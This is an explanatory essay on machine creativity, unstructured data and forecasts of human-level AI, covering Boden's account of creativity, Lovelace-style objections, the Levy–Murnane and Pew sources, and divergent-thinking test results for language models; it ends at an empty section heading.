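# Machine creativity, unstructured data, and the claim that human-level AI is centuries away

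## The three claims and what each one says

Three claims about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together: that computers cannot be truly creative, that they cannot make sense of unstructured data without human help, and that the human brain is so complex that machines with human-level ability are centuries away. These claims assert quite different things, and evidence that refutes one can leave the other two unaffected.

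People can hold the creativity claim and still accept that computers produce poems and pictures, some of them good. The strongest version of the claim is about where the creativity comes from. In a Chicago Tribune opinion piece excerpted in Mind Matters' *McDiarmid* (2026), the writer and podcast host Andrew McDiarmid argues that what people recognise as creativity in AI is human imagination, which reaches the machine through human training data, programming and prompting. The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as producing ideas or things that are new, surprising and valuable, and a machine's poem could in principle be all three. People who ask whether a machine is "truly" creative want something more, perhaps intention, understanding or independence from the programmer. Scientists have not agreed on whether to require it. According to BrainFacts' *Can AI Truly Match Human Creativity?*,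 many researchers doubt that anyone can or should compare the products of human creative thought with what a model generates.

Unstructured data means text, images, sound and other records that do not sit in fields with fixed meanings. A doctor's note that mentions the patient's age partway through is unstructured, while a spreadsheet column headed "date of birth" is structured. A careful defender of the data claim grants that computers store and search unstructured records very well, but argues that computers depend on people to interpret them. People have to write the rules, mark up the examples, decide that two differently spelled names belong to one customer, and check the result. Without those people, on this view, the machine cannot turn the records into a consistent account of anything.

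The centuries claim is that nobody will match the brain's abilities for hundreds of years, because the brain has an enormous number of parts and neuroscientists are a long way from knowing how they work together. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller argued in the New York Times that uploading a mind could take centuries. Miller accepts that emulating a brain is possible, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* emphasizes this concession.

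### The machines in question

Most of the systems that people now argue about are neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes numbers to the next. A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, most of which set how strongly one unit affects another. Training sets these parameters. The network produces an output for an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and this repeats over a vast number of examples. Programmers don't specify which features the network should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

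A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A label is an answer that a person attaches to an example, such as the word "cat" on a photograph. Training a model to predict the next word requires no labels, because the text already contains the answer.

An agent here means a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that the word has no widely accepted definition, while the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that the system work "with little to no human oversight". That condition matters for the data claim because a system can meet it regardless of how much human work went into training it.

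A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems. A model's score can be too high if the test questions appeared in its training data, or too low if the test is too narrow to cover something the model does well in ordinary use.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and people measure the computing used to train a model by counting these operations. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed.

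Human-level AI is a machine that does intellectual tasks about as well as people do. Forecasters define it differently, so a predicted date means little unless one knows which definition it uses. A common and demanding version is called artificial general intelligence, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Its glossary includes creative thinking among those tasks.

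### Never, not now, and not for centuries

That glossary entry exposes a tension between the view that computers can never be creative and the view that human-level AI is a few centuries away. If human-level ability includes creativity, the first view implies that human-level AI will never arrive. Someone can hold both views only by leaving creativity out of "human-level" or by meaning something weaker than "never". In practice, people switch between the two without noticing, so it helps to sort claims by kind before looking at evidence.

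"Machines can never do this" is a claim of impossibility, so one clear counterexample would refute it. No number of failures can prove it, so a defender needs an argument from principle that some feature of computers rules the ability out. Critics can disagree, however, about what counts as a clear counterexample. If a critic requires that a creative work come from a mind with intentions, a brilliant poem from a language model refutes nothing, because the critic never disputed that the poem might be brilliant. If another critic refuses to call any work creative because a computer made it, no case could count against that view, so it is no longer a claim about what machines can do.

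"Machines cannot do this now" is a claim of present inability, and a current test settles it. Such claims go stale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, lists five things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do:

- carry out projects of several days independently;
- produce text free of false statements with very high reliability;
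- do useful robotic work such as household chores;
- solve mathematical and scientific problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning;
- perform as well in languages with a much smaller digital presence as in English.

Novel insight bears on the creativity claim, and independent work over several days bears on the claim about human help. Each item describes AI at the time of writing. If a system managed one of them the following summer, the experts' statement would be out of date, and anyone still quoting it should have checked, but this wouldn't show that the experts had been wrong in December. Such changes can happen quickly. According to the same document, leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts, while no system could do either reliably three years earlier, when ChatGPT launched.

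AI systems often do better in controlled evaluations than in real work, a difference the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evaluation gap". So a good benchmark score shows that a machine can do the tasks on that benchmark, but refuting the claim that no machine can do a particular job requires evidence from the job itself.

The claim that human-level AI is centuries away is a forecast about a date. A machine's failure today is weak evidence for it, since the machine might succeed in ten years or in five hundred. Success on one task doesn't refute it if the forecast concerns the whole range of human ability. Only the arrival of human-level AI would refute it outright, and confirming it would take centuries. In the meantime, critics can challenge its premises. Suppose a forecaster reasons that engineers must first map every connection in the brain, and engineers then reach the same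 abilities without the map. The forecast might still come true for some other reason, but that argument would no longer support it.

### Levy and Murnane on work without rules

Two documents from the early 2010s show how people combine these claims. One is *Dancing with Robots* (2013), a paper on jobs and schooling by the economist Frank Levy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Richard Murnane of Harvard's Graduate School of Education. Levy and Murnane called it a "safe bet" that human work would center on solving unstructured problems, working with new information, and doing non-routine manual tasks. Computers and low-wage workers abroad would do the rest.

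Their argument starts from the premise that computers execute rules. From this they derive two conditions that a task must meet before a computer can take it over from a person. The information condition is that everything the task requires must be available in a form a computer can process. The processing condition is that the processing itself must be expressible in rules, which may be deductive or inductive. A deductive rule is a step-by-step procedure, such as the one an airport kiosk follows to match a credit card to a booking and print a boarding pass. An inductive rule is a statistical equation whose weights come from past cases. Their example is the mortgage software of Fannie Mae, the American housing-finance company, which uses the outcomes of earlier loans to estimate the chance that a borrower will default.

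They define an unstructured problem as one that lacks a rules-based solution. Their examples include a doctor facing strange symptoms, a lawyer writing a convincing brief, and a chef inventing a dish from whatever looked fresh at the market. The most instructive case is a car whose air conditioning blew warm only when the car stopped. Every standard test came back normal. The car had been in a front-end collision, and whoever repaired it had swapped two wires on the radiator fan, so at a red light the fan ran backwards and blew hot air onto the condenser. No one writing diagnostic rules had anticipated this. A mechanic found the fault by checking every possible cause, including things people normally take for granted.

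Working with new information means acquiring it and making sense of it to solve a problem or influence someone's decision. Levy and Murnane think this will remain human work because all information is ambiguous and a listener may not take a message as the speaker meant it. Their Amazon example comes very close to the data claim. They write that a customer could in theory order a novel in a chatty email, but a computer did a poor job of extracting orders from thousands of such emails, particularly when customers forgot the title or misspelled the author. Amazon therefore had customers structure the orders themselves by clicking buttons and filling in boxes.

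The creativity claim and the data claim therefore rest on the same premise. On this account, a computer can't create the chef's dish or interpret the chatty email because nobody can write the rule for doing so.

The premise that computers execute rules is true, but it proves less than it seems to. Inductive rules count as rules, and a neural network is an inductive rule in exactly this sense, a gigantic equation whose weights come from training on past cases. The premise therefore holds for language models too, but it doesn't establish how much such rules can do. That depends on data and training, and can be found out only by trying. The definition of an unstructured problem causes a further difficulty. If such a problem by definition has no rules-based solution, then any problem a computer solves was never unstructured, and the claim is impossible to refute. The examples can still be tested,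 by seeing whether a computer can write a convincing brief and extract an order from a rambling email.

To their credit, Levy and Murnane treat the boundary as movable, heading this part of the argument "What Computers Don't Do (Yet)". They note that faster chips and larger datasets were slowly reducing the need for structure, from an IBM machine that recognised 16 spoken words in 1962 to a phone that could look up a basketball score on request. Their two-page summary, *How Computers Are Transforming American Jobs* (2013), likewise places many less-structured tasks beyond computers in "today's workplaces". These are claims about what computers could not do at the time. The safe bet at the end of the longer paper is an undated forecast, and the argument about rules connects those limits to it.

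### What experts told Pew in 2014

The other document, Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), reports what people said when Pew and Elon University asked whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Between November 2013 and January 2014, Pew and Elon invited more than 12,000 people. They contacted experts from earlier rounds, experts they had found by researching who gets quoted on technology, and people on the mailing lists of internet researchers and of Pew itself. Recipients chose whether to take part. In all, 2,551 people answered at least one question, and 1,896 answered the one about jobs. Of the respondents, 19% described themselves as research scientists, and a third chose "other" as their main area of interest. Pew calls the exercise a canvassing rather than a survey and warns that the results apply only to the people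 who replied.

Of the people Pew surveyed, 48% expected AI and robots to displace more jobs than they created, and 52% did not. The journalist John Markoff objected that Pew had not offered the answer he thought correct, "too hard to predict". Most people on both sides expected large technical advances and disagreed about the economy, so the split should not be read as a vote on what machines can do.

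One of the reasons Pew reports in its key findings is that a number of respondents, whom it did not count publicly, thought jobs requiring empathy, creativity, judgment or critical thinking would "never succumb to widespread automation". Optimists about employment were not the only ones who believed this. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst who feared mass joblessness, cited an Oxford analysis according to which automation could affect up to half of all jobs and leave only work that called for heuristics or creativity. Judith Donath of Harvard's Berkman Center disagreed with both camps, and expected software to progress from crowd scenes in films to speaking parts and eventually to whole films.

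Pew's "never" also covers respondents who held different views. Celia Pearce, who taught digital media at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did mean never, and listed creativity, intuition and storytelling among the things that computers "will never be able to achieve fully". The word "fully" makes her claim harder to refute, since a critic could concede that a machine had written a fine story and still find something missing. An anonymous respondent reserved creativity and the arts for people only "for the time being", having seen no sign that a machine could produce an award-winning screenplay or a work of scholarly genius. One such screenplay would refute Pearce if she accepted it as a clear case, but it would be consistent with the anonymous respondent's view, which left open that machines might later succeed.

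John Lazzaro, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, felt that 2025 was too soon for human-level AI. He put the adult brain at about 500 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and allowed that enough racks of advanced chips might be able to simulate their pattern-recognition abilities. But he thought that nobody yet knew all the algorithms to run on those chips, and that a research community takes decades to work out ideas that fundamental. He did expect the ideas to come someday.

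## What "true creativity" means, and whether a machine could have it

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, a definition she applies to jokes, cooking recipes and vacuum cleaners as well as symphonies. She treats creativity as a matter of degree, and would have people ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative. Much of the dispute about machine creativity comes from people who want a yes-or-no answer.

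An idea can be new to its maker, which Boden calls psychological creativity, or new in history, meaning that as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Suppose a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea four centuries earlier, but she still had to think of it. Anything new in history is also new to its maker, so anyone who wants to know how minds produce ideas should study newness to the maker. For a language model, this is harder to establish than newness in history, because the model was very probably trained on *Macbeth* and thousands of essays about it.

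### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden distinguishes three ways of being creative. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they compared the atom to the solar system. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes a machine example, JAPE, which composed punning riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." JAPE used a network of more than 30,000 linked entries on the meaning, spelling, pronunciation and grammatical class of words, along with its programmers' rules for nine types of joke. Boden thinks the riddles are good enough for a Christmas cracker.

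Exploration takes place inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thought with its own rules, most of which its users couldn't state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) repeats her example of Dickens, who described Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens explored that freedom by using seven. A machine example is AARON, a program by the painter Harold Cohen. It produced thousands of drawings in a consistent style, and galleries including the Tate exhibited its work.

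Transformation changes the rules of the space itself, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, dropped the assumption that carbon molecules are open strings and proposed that benzene is a ring. Boden's machine example is a graphics program by Karl Sims. It made random changes to its own image-generating code, sometimes nesting one piece of code inside another, and the resulting images could look nothing like the ones they came from. But a person chose which images the program would "breed" from, and Boden doubts that it produced new styles, because it could never keep to one style for long.

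A better example came about by accident. Researchers at the University of Sussex were using random variation and selection to evolve an oscillator circuit in real hardware, and they got a crude radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The circuit had acquired a new kind of sensor, which critics had argued an artificial system could never do, though they accepted that it could improve the sensors its designers foresaw. The result also depended on the order in which someone had set the switches and on a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in, so Boden doubts that anyone could do this on purpose.

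Boden thought in 2009 that combination was the hardest of these for a computer, though most people would guess it is the easiest, because a program needs something like an adult's lifetime of associations to make apt combinations. Language models have since learned a great many associations from text. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) accepts that agents built on them can combine and explore, but denies that they can transform, on the grounds that their tools embody people's current conception of a field and that the underlying model is a probabilistic model of human language. The paper also calls testing for transformation an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, which should lower confidence in its denial.

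Even if the denial were right, it isn't obvious how much would follow. Any rule change, however small, makes new things possible, so Boden finds no sharp line between exploring a style and transforming it. She adds that the great majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, as was most of Mozart's career.

### What "true" adds

According to Boden, many people would refuse to call a computer creative even if it produced theories as ground-breaking as Einstein's. A product test, which judges only the output, cannot persuade them because they have a process requirement, a condition on how the work came about.

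Some psychologists reject process requirements altogether. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes Teresa Amabile's view that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". The philosopher Berys Gaut gives a good counterexample, in which you accidentally knock over some paints in a studio and they spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original picture. The picture is new, surprising and valuable, but you haven't been creative, because you were merely lucky. So some process requirement seems right, at least when we are judging the maker, but it is hard to find one that rules out the spilled paint without also ruling out most artists.

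The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposed conditions for creativity. Maria Kronfeldner requires that the maker did not copy the idea, and that it came spontaneously, without full foresight. Gaut agrees about spontaneity, arguing that somebody who follows an exact plan to a known result isn't creating. He and several other philosophers also require that an agent made the thing. Arguments against machine creativity usually rely on stronger conditions than these.

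### Lovelace's objection

The oldest of these arguments dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, quotes her statement that the engine "has no pretensions to *originate* anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. As an argument about creativity it runs:

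1. A computer does only what people order it to do.
2. Creating something means originating it, and nobody originates anything by carrying out an order.
3. Therefore a computer cannot create.

By Riedl's account, Alan Turing recast the question in 1950 as whether a machine can ever "take us by surprise", and machines plainly can. Boden adds that if programmers could tell a computer explicitly what to do, there would be no bugs. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned to beat him. Cohen called himself a first-class colorist and his painting program, AARON, a world-class one, and admitted that he wouldn't have had the courage to use some of its color schemes.

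The word "order" is ambiguous here. A computer does what people order in the sense that it follows its program. But a program usually specifies a procedure, and the person who wrote it may have no idea what the procedure will produce. Lovelace's defenders can rule out origination only if people ordered the result as well, and nobody ordered AARON's colors.

Robert Marks, a professor at Baylor University, thinks a program's result is not creative, however surprising, if it follows from what the programmer decided to program. In Mind Matters' *Six Limitations of Artificial Intelligence As We Know It*, he describes a simulation in which "bullies" hunted "dweebs", and a program evolved ways for the dweeb colony to survive as long as possible. The dweebs ended up sacrificing themselves one at a time to make the colony last longer. This astonished Marks, but when he went back to the code, he found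 that the strategy was among the millions of solutions he had allowed for.

Marks is right that surprise isn't enough for creativity, since dice can surprise people too. But his reason for dismissing the dweebs would rule out far too much. Every sonnet is among the possible arrangements of the alphabet, and nobody thinks less of Shakespeare for it. Whatever a computer does follows from its program and inputs, so under Marks's rule no computer output could count as creative, however good it was.

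### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. They objected that the Turing Test, which a machine passes by convincing people that it is human, encourages programmers to build tricksters. In Riedl's summary, a machine passes their alternative if it produces something by a process it can repeat, so that a hardware fluke doesn't count, and if neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller wording, which requires the explanation to be in terms of the machine's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

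A sceptic can use this to argue that no machine originates anything. The sceptic reasons that a machine originates something only if its designers cannot explain the output, and that they always can, given enough time, because they built the machine. Riedl reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable for this reason. The criticism extends to machines that learn, because the designer could work out what data must have led to the output.

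With neural networks, it is much less clear that designers can always explain what their systems produce. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) judged that generative models that learn without labels are closer to passing the test, because no expert guides them. An engineer can describe a language model's layers, training text and training algorithm and still be unable to say why it produced one metaphor rather than another.

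Whether this counts as passing depends on how detailed the engineer's explanation must be. If a general account of the training is enough, no machine will ever pass, and the test merely restates the sceptic's conclusion. If the engineer has to trace this metaphor to its particular causes, language models often pass already, and they pass as easily with a clumsy limerick or a wrong sum as with a fine poem. The result can also change when neither the model nor the poem has. If researchers learned next year how to trace the metaphor, the model would fail a test it used to pass. The test measures what designers know, which is worth measuring, but it is a poor guide to creativity.

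Marks also appeals to the test, but he applies it differently. He grants that some results from AlphaGo, a program that defeated a human master at the board game Go, were surprising, but he doesn't count them as creative because the program was still playing Go. He would see creativity if it had gone on to give investment advice or forecast the weather without additional programming. This tests breadth and has little to do with explanation. Today's language models come much closer to passing than AlphaGo did, since the same model can write a sonnet and discuss a pension fund, though its training text contained many examples of both.

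Riedl's own version, Lovelace 2.0, leaves out the designer. An evaluator picks a type of work and sets as many constraints as she likes, and a referee vetoes demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's sample task is a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and a talking cat helps the girl save the world. Evaluators add constraints until the machine fails, and its score is how far it gets on average. No story generator could pass in 2014. An ordinary chatbot can now write the talking-cat story on request, without being told how. But Riedl deliberately ignores artistic merit and asks only for amateur competence, so a pass does not show whether a machine has "true" creativity.

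### Understanding and what cannot be computed

A different argument comes from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives Chinese characters, and uses a rule book to look up which characters to send back. People outside think the person knows Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols, which is all a computer does, does not amount to understanding. If true creativity requires understanding, then no computer is truly creative. The Next Web's *AI is incredibly smart, but it will never match human creativity* (2019) argues similarly, concluding that true creativity cannot come from a system that only takes input, performs mathematical functions and presents an output.

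The usual reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system, and that asking whether he understands Chinese is like asking whether a single brain cell does. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. Philosophers haven't settled this. A more modest reply, specific to creativity, is that Searle's story assumes from the start that the room's answers are good. If the room produced an original and moving poem, his argument would show that no one inside understood it, but it would give no reason to think less of the poem.

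A critic who says creativity requires understanding needs to specify what the maker must understand. If makers must understand how their work came about, many artists don't qualify as creative. Plato had Socrates say that poets produce great poetry through a kind of divine possession rather than knowledge, and Pearson and colleagues cite Boden and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan for the observation that artists often cannot explain afterwards how they made their work. If makers need only understand the words on the page, poets easily qualify, and whether a language model does too is the question Searle was arguing about.

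Marks makes a more mathematical argument that computers can never be creative. Computers can run only algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures, and Turing proved that some tasks have no algorithm. Marks thinks creativity is one of those tasks.

The facts about computers and Turing are correct. Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But Marks has no comparable proof about creativity. In the Mind Matters interview he says only that creativity, sentience and consciousness are "probably" impossible to simulate with a program. Turing's theorem concerns a general method for infinitely many cases, whereas a poem or a proof is a finite string of symbols, and for any finite string there is a program that prints it. So a creative work cannot be non-computable. Marks would have to mean that people produce such works by a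 process no algorithm could reproduce, and he gives no evidence that such a process exists.

Marks also argues that computers can only interpolate within the data they have, while Galileo and Einstein had to discard what they were given and come up with something brand new. To his credit, he calls creativity the "biggest testable thing" that computers will never do, so discoveries by machines could prove him wrong. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes a narrower limit, and only for current models, which it says can prove new theorems from established premises but cannot form original premises from experience of the world. Later systems could overcome this limit without any dispute over the meaning of "true".

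Axios' 2017 article *Computers and humans and super-creativity* also appeals to a proof, but doesn't give it. The article presents an expert's argument that every creative solution uses some new or overlooked feature of a problem, and that nobody can list all of a thing's obscure features. Even if the proof exists, it can't show that people have something computers lack, because by the article's own account the limit applies to both. An inventor also doesn't need the complete list, only one obscure feature that is the right one.

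### Intention and agency

The most careful philosophical case against machine creativity concerns intention. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, argue that nothing is creative unless the right kind of process produced it, and Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, apply the idea to AI art, holding that real creativity expresses agency. They think that anyone who looked at a sunset and called it creative would be talking nonsense, however beautiful and unusual the sunset. As Pearson and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument is about praise:

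1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they did, which requires that they acted intentionally.
3. Current AI systems have no intentions.
4. Therefore it is a mistake to call them creative.

One could dispute the claim that current systems have no intentions, since some philosophers attribute intentions to anything, conscious or not, whose behavior they can best predict by doing so. That quickly becomes an argument about the word "intention", and Pearson and colleagues don't take it up. They accept that AI lacks conscious intentions but deny that creativity requires them.

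Pearson and colleagues start from a suggestion by Langland-Hassan. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonize. The harmony is not an accident, but the guitar didn't intend it. Training tunes a neural network in a comparable way, and a songwriter's genes and experience tune the songwriter. So a result can be neither accidental nor intended, and the spilled paint example shows only that accidents don't count. Pearson and colleagues think tuning alone is too weak a requirement, because a tuned machine might produce the same picture forever, or produce one good picture and break. They require an ability, which means the maker must be organized so that it can repeatedly produce new and valuable things, and not at random.

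On this account, intentions are evidence that a creator could succeed again. When a sculptor says what she is going to make and then makes it, observers have good reason to think she could do it again. A long run of good work, or knowing that someone designed a system for the purpose, can give them the same assurance. This account handles the spilled paint example at least as well as the intention requirement does, and it doesn't disqualify the songwriter whose tune comes to mind unprompted.

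The evidence about how people use the word is more mixed than Pearson and colleagues would like. They searched books and news up to 2022 and found a steep rise in the phrase "creative AI", but they acknowledge that the count includes sentences denying that such a thing exists. They also cite a survey by Caterina Moruzzi in which people rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. Paul and Stokes would predict roughly this result, but it would also be expected if people treat agency as a clue to ability. Pearson and colleagues' paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, though its main argument doesn't depend on the word counts.

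Perhaps the machine's work does have intentions behind it, those of the people who built, trained and prompted it. McDiarmid's complaint that AI creativity is borrowed human imagination is a version of this argument. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people can foresee what a large model will produce. That is true of the programmers, but the prompter may deserve more credit than Pearson and colleagues allow, since *On the Creativity of AI Agents* finds a strong correlation between the creativity of a prompt and that of the result. Credit can be shared, in proportions that vary from work to work.

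Copyright depends on who the author is, not on whether the work is new. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that the author must be a human being, so the computer scientist Stephen Thaler could not register a picture that listed his "Creativity Machine" as sole author. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, which leaves that ruling in place (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

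### Hard cases

The composer David Cope spent 25 years building a database of musical features for a program called EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), which wrote new pieces in the style of Bach, Chopin and others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed that traditional AI techniques could not compose music of human quality. According to Boden, he changed his mind after playing through EMI's "Chopin mazurkas". Other listeners refused to hear the pieces once they knew a program had written them. In 2005 Cope destroyed the database, partly because people treated the scores as endlessly reproducible computer output, and he thought a finite body of work might be better received.

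EMI's best pieces are creative by Boden's definition, because they explore existing styles. If Cope sorted through EMI's output and released only the good pieces, he would deserve some of the credit, but how much depends on what he had to sort through. If every third mazurka was worth hearing, most of the credit would still belong to the program. If he had sorted through random notes instead, he would almost certainly not have found a mazurka in his lifetime, and any he did find would be almost entirely his own achievement. Human selection therefore doesn't settle whether a machine is creative, just as Ezra Pound's heavy cuts to *The Waste Land* didn't stop it from being T. S. Eliot's poem. It helps to know what share of a machine artist's unselected output is worth keeping.

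Evolution is a harder case for philosophers because it produced eyes and wings without a mind or a plan. Boden calls it hugely creative, while Gaut won't apply the word even to a tree that grows an elegant canopy. Evolution counts as creative under the ability account, because natural selection keeps what works and so can repeatedly produce new and useful forms.

Finally, a church organist who has played only Bach and his imitators all her life might write decent new chorales in that style. Most people would call this creative, in a modest way, even though she learned everything from other people's music and breaks none of its rules.

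The requirements that critics propose sort these cases as follows, with some verdicts open to argument:

| Requirement | EMI | Evolution | Random generator | Organist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not copy the work | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Can do it again, not by luck | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Selects its own best results | Fails if Cope selects | Meets, by natural selection | Fails | Meets |
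| Owes nothing to others' work | Fails | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Changes the rules of a style | Fails | Meets, over long periods | Has no style to change | Fails |
| Understands the work | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meets, at least in part |
| Consciously intends the work | Fails | Fails | Fails | Usually meets |

Anyone who disqualifies machines because they learned from human work must also disqualify the organist and everyone else who learned a craft. Requiring creative work to change the rules would exclude most professionals on most days. Requiring the maker to intend the exact result is even worse, because it conflicts with spontaneity. Someone who already has the whole poem in mind has finished creating it. Gaut, who wants both intention and spontaneity, needs a looser kind of intention, such as setting out to write a poem without knowing what it will say.

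The requirements against copying and luck remain reasonable, and machines can meet both. It is reasonable to ask artists who work alone to select their own best results, and experiments can test whether a given machine can do this. Understanding and the looser kind of intention also remain reasonable requirements, in the sense that they exclude very few people. A critic can consistently argue that a computer will never be truly creative because it will never have either, but this gives the critic no reason to be surprised if a machine writes an excellent novel. Boden thinks neither side can conclusively refute the other on whether a computer could be truly creative in this sense.

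## How machines score on creative writing and tests of imagination

In a product test, researchers score what a machine produced and compare it with what people produce under the same instructions. They can do this without first agreeing on what intention or understanding is. Many researchers have borrowed tests that psychologists had already developed for people.

One of the oldest creativity tests is the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), which asks for unusual uses for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical use and a paperweight is a more creative one. Wenger and Kenett (2025) explain in *We're Different, We're the Same* that raters score how many uses someone lists, how original they are, how much they differ from each other, and how detailed they are. The number of uses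 is a bad way to compare people with machines, because a language model can list them much faster than a person can. Originality is a better measure, but it usually depends on the raters' own sense of what is creative.

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) needs no raters. Participants name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, avoiding proper nouns and technical terms. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A program takes the first seven valid words and looks up each in GloVe, which represents every word as a long list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. For each pair of words, it computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance is 1 minus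 the cosine, and the score is the average distance over all 21 pairs, multiplied by 100. Scores typically fall between 50 and 100.

A smaller example uses three words and invented cosines. Suppose someone answers "cat, dog, justice". Cat and dog have a cosine of 0.80, cat and justice 0.10, and dog and justice 0.06. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives distances of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.94, which average 0.68, so the score is 68. If the person replaces "dog" with "volcano", which has a cosine of 0.15 with cat and 0.08 with justice, the distances become 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, and the score rises to 89.

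A list like "cat, volcano, justice" isn't an idea, though, let alone a valuable one. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) objects that the DAT mainly captures novelty, and compares language models with two uncreative programs, one that picks random dictionary words and one that exploits the scoring rule. Random nouns may well score high, since most nouns have little to do with each other. The AUT is a bit closer to creativity as Boden defines it, because a use has to work. But neither test involves picking the best of many ideas, developing it, or recognizing a bad one.

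The best argument for the DAT is that people who do well on it also tend to do well on other tests of creativity. Researchers found this correlation in people, and it may not hold for a machine that produces its words differently.

### The average person and the top half

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They compared 100,000 English speakers with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, each of which produced 500 lists. The people were half men and half women, spread evenly over five age groups, and had heard about the test from the news, social media or friends. OpenAI's GPT-4 and several other leading models beat the average person, and Google's GeminiPro roughly tied. But the top half of people averaged higher than any model, and the top quarter and top tenth did better still.

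Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues infer that fears of AI replacing creative professionals are premature. Lists of nouns are weak evidence for that, and the average of the top half of people is also a harder standard than it sounds. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that average sits at about the 79th percentile, so a model could fall short of it and still beat three people in four. GPT-4's average score was higher than 72% of the human scores when its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was turned up.

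Luck is also a problem. The researchers chose the top half of people by their scores on this same test, so the group includes some who happened to have a good day. The model's score is an average of 500 attempts. It would be fairer to identify creative people another way, such as by their published work, and then give them the test. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the usual comparison between humans and machines oversimplified, and separates more creative people from less creative ones.

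Exact percentiles are not very reliable. In Chen and Ding's *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the same test when set to always choose the most probable next word. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) review research up to June 2026 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*. They find that models beat the average person on divergent-thinking tasks in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. On a bell curve, this means beating about 69% of people at the low end and more than 99% at the high end. They also report that the advantage depends partly on how many answers the models give, and that top human performers still outscore the models in large samples.

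Newer models don't always do better. GPT-4-turbo scored well below the older GPT-4, and *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that gains shrink as models get larger. Results also vary by test. Wenger and Kenett gave three tests to language models and 102 people. The models did slightly better on the AUT and the DAT, while people did slightly better on Forward Flow, in which participants start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind.

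### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

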